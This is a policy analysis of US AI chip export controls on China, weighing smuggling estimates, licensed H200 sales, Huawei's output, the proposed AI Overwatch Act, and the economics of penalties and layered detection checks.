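Even if many chips leak, export controls can leave China with much less computing power than it would otherwise buy. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which gave the country roughly a third of its AI computing power. But according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, within six months of the US agreeing to license some sales, companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips there, about seven times the number smuggled.

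Some critics say the leaks make the controls pointless, while others say the controls are effective enough to push China into building its own chips.

### Where China's computing power comes from

| Source | Chips | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | about 466,000 | 2024–25 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Nvidia's H20, sold legally | $18 billion worth | 2024 to April 2025 | about 220,000 |
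| Huawei's Ascend chips | about 1.3 million | 2024–25 | about 750,000 |
| Licensed Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X | 879,868 approved, very few delivered by July 2026 | December 2025 to May 2026 | 0.9–1.2 million if all arrived |
| Chips rented abroad | no reliable total | | |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI. The Huawei row uses estimates by Patel and colleagues, who put shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists specifications that give Huawei's 910C about 0.76 times the speed of an H100, and the older 910B about 0.38 times.

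Huawei's output is uncertain. Blablová and Rahman cite a report that Huawei made only 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. Much of the output depended on dies that TSMC made for Huawei's front companies, so part of China's "domestic" supply leaked through the controls.

### The case that the controls are futile

Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, comes closest to this view. She writes that buyers have "systematically evaded" the controls since 2022, through networks that adapt when the rules tighten. In a March 2026 case, the defendants allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and signed false statements that the servers were not going to China. She adds that Chinese companies in the United States can lawfully buy the same chips there.

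This case looks even stronger at the top of Epoch AI's range, where smugglers supplied more than half of China's computing power.

But that share doesn't show how much more China would have had without the controls. China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would have nearly tripled that total. Forkast, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s at roughly $27,000 each, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock.

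Applications and orders probably overstate demand. Customers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need, and two sellers may apply to supply the same buyer. Even if only a third of the 3.4 million reflected real demand, Chinese companies wanted more chips in those months than smugglers had delivered in two years.

Kozlowskyj expects Washington to tighten the rules, and doesn't conclude that it should abandon the controls. She quotes an estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing capacity as China if it exported no chips there.

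### The case that leaky controls still hold China back

In April 2026, after a classified briefing, the chairmen of two House committees, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, said that the controls had strengthened America's lead (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). In the same statement, they accused China of smuggling, of using American chips remotely and of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The public cannot check the evidence they saw, and both men had already sponsored a bill to tighten the controls.

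Public estimates point the same way. If 660,000 H100e is 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, the world has about 22 million. Patel and colleagues write that the United States controls more than 70 percent of the total, or at least 15.4 million. That gives the following rough comparison for the end of 2025:

| Smuggled H100e | China's total | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 13 times |
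| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 10 times |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 8 times |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 5.5 times |

So smuggling may have cut the American lead by more than a third without coming close to closing it. The leak is large compared with China's supply but small compared with America's, so whether it is small enough to tolerate, one of the standards of success set out at the start, depends on which baseline is used.

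The comparison doesn't prove that the controls created the lead, because American companies spend far more on data centres and would be ahead anyway. It also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Patel and colleagues make a more direct argument based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted next to the processor. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks of it. In September 2025 they calculated that China's memory industry could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of these chips in 2026, whereas Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory weren't short. They also report that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model.

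Their forecast now looks too low. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). At that rate it would ship about 1.1 million in 2026, far more than the forecast but far below 5 million. Some of the accelerators shipped may have been weaker chips or used stockpiled or smuggled memory, which the forecast excluded.

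### The case that the controls backfire

Todd Tiahrt, the former congressman who wrote the Townhall article, thinks the chip controls are repeating a mistake he made in 1998, when he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, known as "ITAR-free" after those rules. Tiahrt notes that Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, and argues that customers who have built their software around one country's chips are hard to win back.

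President Trump has similarly argued that selling H200s would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

The controls have surely made Chinese customers more willing to buy from Huawei, but Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022. Blablová and Rahman point out that its 2017 AI plan already named hardware as a weakness. When Washington allowed H20 and H200 sales, Chinese authorities obstructed them, which suggests that American supply would not have ended China's effort to make its own chips.

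The extra Huawei chips also replace little of what the controls withhold. Huawei shipped up to 272,000 more accelerators in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If all of them were 910Cs, they added about 207,000 H100e, or 6 percent of the number of chips companies applied to ship to China over roughly the same months. Even if the controls caused all of that growth, they could still have reduced China's computing power.

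The balance could change over a decade, because a factory built today keeps producing. Satellites are an imperfect guide, though, because the foreign manufacturers could already make the parts they needed, whereas China cannot yet replace the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman put the share of working chips at SMIC, Huawei's foundry, below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for the same class of process. They also described Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented. They expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind unless the controls weakened or it solved several hard problems in record time.

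John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argues that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip whose parts it had bought illegally through shell companies (The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). If he is right, some of the evidence for the backfire argument instead shows poor enforcement.

### Is enforcement or policy the bigger gap?

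Far more chips have reached China through smuggling than through licensed H200 sales. In July 2026, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). Nvidia has since stopped selling them to China.

BIS approved the export of more computing power to China in six months than smugglers are thought to have delivered in two years. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* cites approvals such as 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, but reports that the records still mark the orders as "not shipped". Chinese obstruction and Nvidia's decision kept most of the chips out of China, and either could change.

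The approvals also raise doubts about who gets the chips. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approval for a combined 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links. Defenders of the H200 rule, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), say that it bars sales to military users. Being on the list doesn't prove that a company would use these chips for the military, but BIS would find it hard to check how the company uses them inside China.

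A delay before a rule takes effect can also leave a gap. BIS announced controls on advanced memory on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Those shipments were still legal, so customs officers and inspectors could not have stopped them. At eight stacks per chip, 7 million stacks is enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 665,000 H100e, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips. Huawei would also need enough dies to use the memory.

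Renting chips was another policy gap until November 2026, when a licence rule began to cover large rentals. The remaining task is to find customers who evade it.

### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over licensed sales. Mast introduced it in December 2025, and his committee approved it 42–2 the next month, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Eastland reports that in early December 2026, both it and the Chip Security Act were headed for the annual defence bill but had not yet become law.

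The original version of the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require Commerce to send Congress each proposed licence for China at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto it, so Congress would normally need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

Mast's June 2026 amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, is stricter. The final text may differ, but the amendment divides chips roughly as follows:

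| Chip | Treatment |
|---|---|
| TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Commerce must refuse every licence |
| First sold after 1 January 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more | Commerce must refuse every licence |
| Older and slower, such as the H200 | Commerce may approve after certification and a 30-day review |

The rule for new chips would stop Nvidia from designing another product to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H800 and H20. BIS already refuses licences for Blackwell chips by default, so the main effect for those chips would be to stop an administration from reversing that policy.

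The amendment would immediately cancel existing licences, including the 880,000 H200 approvals. It would also require Commerce to refuse new licences until 14 days after the government gives Congress a national AI strategy. Commerce would then have to certify, among other things, that a sale would not harm America's advantage in total computing power. A strict reading of that condition could rule out almost any large sale.

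Accounts differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) gives 18 months for the Senate version, and Eastland reports at least 18 months for the agreed version. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a November draft as permanent. Eastland adds that the bill has provisions against remote access.

None of this would help BIS find smuggled servers. The Act could make smuggling more profitable by reducing the legal supply, so its effect depends partly on the enforcement measures that pass with it.

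### What smuggled chips cost their users

A smuggled chip is a worse purchase than a legal one even if it works perfectly, most obviously because it costs more. A high premium limits how much computing power a buyer can get, even if the seller never runs out. Suppose a Chinese company has $1 billion to spend on eight-chip servers that normally cost $500,000 each. At the normal price it gets 16,000 chips. At double the price it gets 8,000, and at five times the price, which some dealers asked in late 2026, it gets 3,200.

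Waiting usually does less harm. If a chip stays useful for five years, a two-month delay wastes about 3 percent of its life. The delay can do more harm if a whole project is waiting for the last few servers.

Another drawback of smuggled chips is that Nvidia refuses to support or repair them. After the Florida arrests in November 2025, its spokesman John Rizzo also said that data centres are "massive and complex systems", which makes smuggling "extremely difficult and risky", according to Maruccia's report.

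Spare chips can make up for some of the missing repairs. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 45 replacements a year at the failure rate of the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier. At $50,000 each, these would cost $2.25 million, less than half a percent of the $500 million price of the cluster's chips. Independent repair shops in China can also fix some faults. Users would have more trouble with a rare software fault that only Nvidia's engineers understood.

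Building one large cluster is harder, because many dealers sell a few hundred chips at a time. A buyer who collects 10,000 chips from different dealers may end up with several chip types and server designs. When chips train an AI model together, the faster ones often have to wait for the slower ones, so a mixed cluster wastes some of its computing power. Running finished models is easier, since each server can work separately.

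A well-connected buyer may avoid this problem. Super Micro servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China within a few weeks. At $31,000 per chip, that would be more than 16,000 chips, enough for one large and fairly uniform cluster if they all went to the same place.

### The reports about DeepSeek

The best-known test of Nvidia's claim involves DeepSeek. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had reportedly installed the servers in data centres outside China, waited for inspectors to approve them, then taken them apart and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched, and nobody has proved the report in court.

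If the report is right, several thousand chips would be enough for serious work. Three thousand B200s have about the computing power of 6,800 H100s and could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 17 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them nearly six months at peak speed, or about 14 months at a more realistic 40 percent of peak.

Such a cluster would therefore be small by frontier standards but still very useful. The report also suggests that a company with strong engineers found smuggled Nvidia chips worth the trouble, despite the lack of support. Nvidia is probably right that smuggled chips are expensive and inconvenient, but it goes too far in calling them "impractical".

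### Would larger fines deter smugglers?

A smuggler who cares only about money will stop when:

chance of being caught × penalty > profit

Peters, the BIS enforcement chief, told Congress in February 2026 that penalties could start at four times the value of the illegal transaction, or "dramatically higher", Mangalorean reports. US law currently caps BIS's civil penalties for large deals at twice the transaction's value. The table applies both levels to deals and prices reported in the press, using the original purchase price as the transaction value.

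| Goods | Bought for | Sold for | Chance of being caught needed, penalty of 2× | Chance needed, penalty of 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | 14% | 7% |
| About 2,000 chips | $50 million | $103 million | 53% | 27% |
| One B300 server, December 2026 | $1.2 million | $3 million | 75% | 38% |
| One B300 server, November 2026 | $500,000 | $3 million | impossible | impossible |

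If about 25 percent of smuggling is detected, as Epoch AI assumes, a penalty of four times the chips' original price would, on average, cancel the profit from selling them at double that price. When chips sell for more than five times the original price, the profit exceeds the penalty, so smuggling would be profitable even if it were always punished, unless the authorities also seized the proceeds.

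A smuggler who is detected may not pay the full penalty. If only one in five did, the chance of punishment would be 5 percent, and the penalty would have to be 20 times the value to deter someone who doubles their money.

Recent collections suggest the real figure is low. BIS reported about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution for fiscal 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, worth about $8.4 billion at $30,000 each. Even if every dollar collected had come from chip smugglers, they would have paid about 3 cents per dollar of chips, compared with a typical profit of 50 cents to a dollar. Some penalties come years after the smuggling, so the eventual figure could be higher.

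The model leaves out prison, which many people fear more than a fine and which a shell company cannot take on for its owner. Large sellers also fear losing their export rights and reputation. Higher fines would therefore have the most effect on server builders and distributors, which can pay and have legal business to protect. Peters warned that fines must also leave companies a reason to report their own violations.

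Penalties that don't stop smuggling can still make it more expensive. A smuggler with a 5 percent chance of being fined four times the chips' value needs to charge an extra 20 percent to cover the risk. That would help if the aim is to raise the cost of evasion, but it would not by itself keep the volume of smuggling small.

### Why several checks can fail together

No single check has to catch everything. If one check catches a share d₁ of illegal shipments, another catches d₂, and so on, and their failures are unrelated, together they catch:

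1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)…

Three independent checks that each catch half of smuggled shipments would together catch 87.5 percent of them (1 − 0.5³). This is the best argument for combining customer screening, inspections and location tests, since together they can catch most smuggled chips even if each misses many.

But the failures are often related, because a smuggler with the money and contacts to defeat one check is more likely to defeat the next. The defendants in the Super Micro case, for example, allegedly prepared the same replica servers for both the company's auditors and the Commerce Department.

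Suppose half of all smuggled shipments come from careless smugglers and half from careful ones. Each check catches 90 percent of the careless smugglers' shipments but only 10 percent of the careful smugglers', so it still catches half of all shipments on average. Three checks together catch 99.9 percent of shipments from careless smugglers but only 27 percent from careful ones, or 63.5 percent overall.

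The result is worse if careful smugglers' shipments each contain ten times as many chips as other smugglers' shipments, because the three checks then catch only 34 percent of the chips. Officials could report that they had stopped most smuggling attempts while most of the computing power still reached China.

A fourth check of the same kind would raise the share of shipments caught from 63.5 to only 67 percent. A check that caught half of each group would raise it to 82 percent. That check has to rest on evidence the smuggler doesn't control, such as confirmation from the power company, a timed reply from the chip or a tip from an employee. Another request for a signed statement would mostly catch people the first request had already caught.
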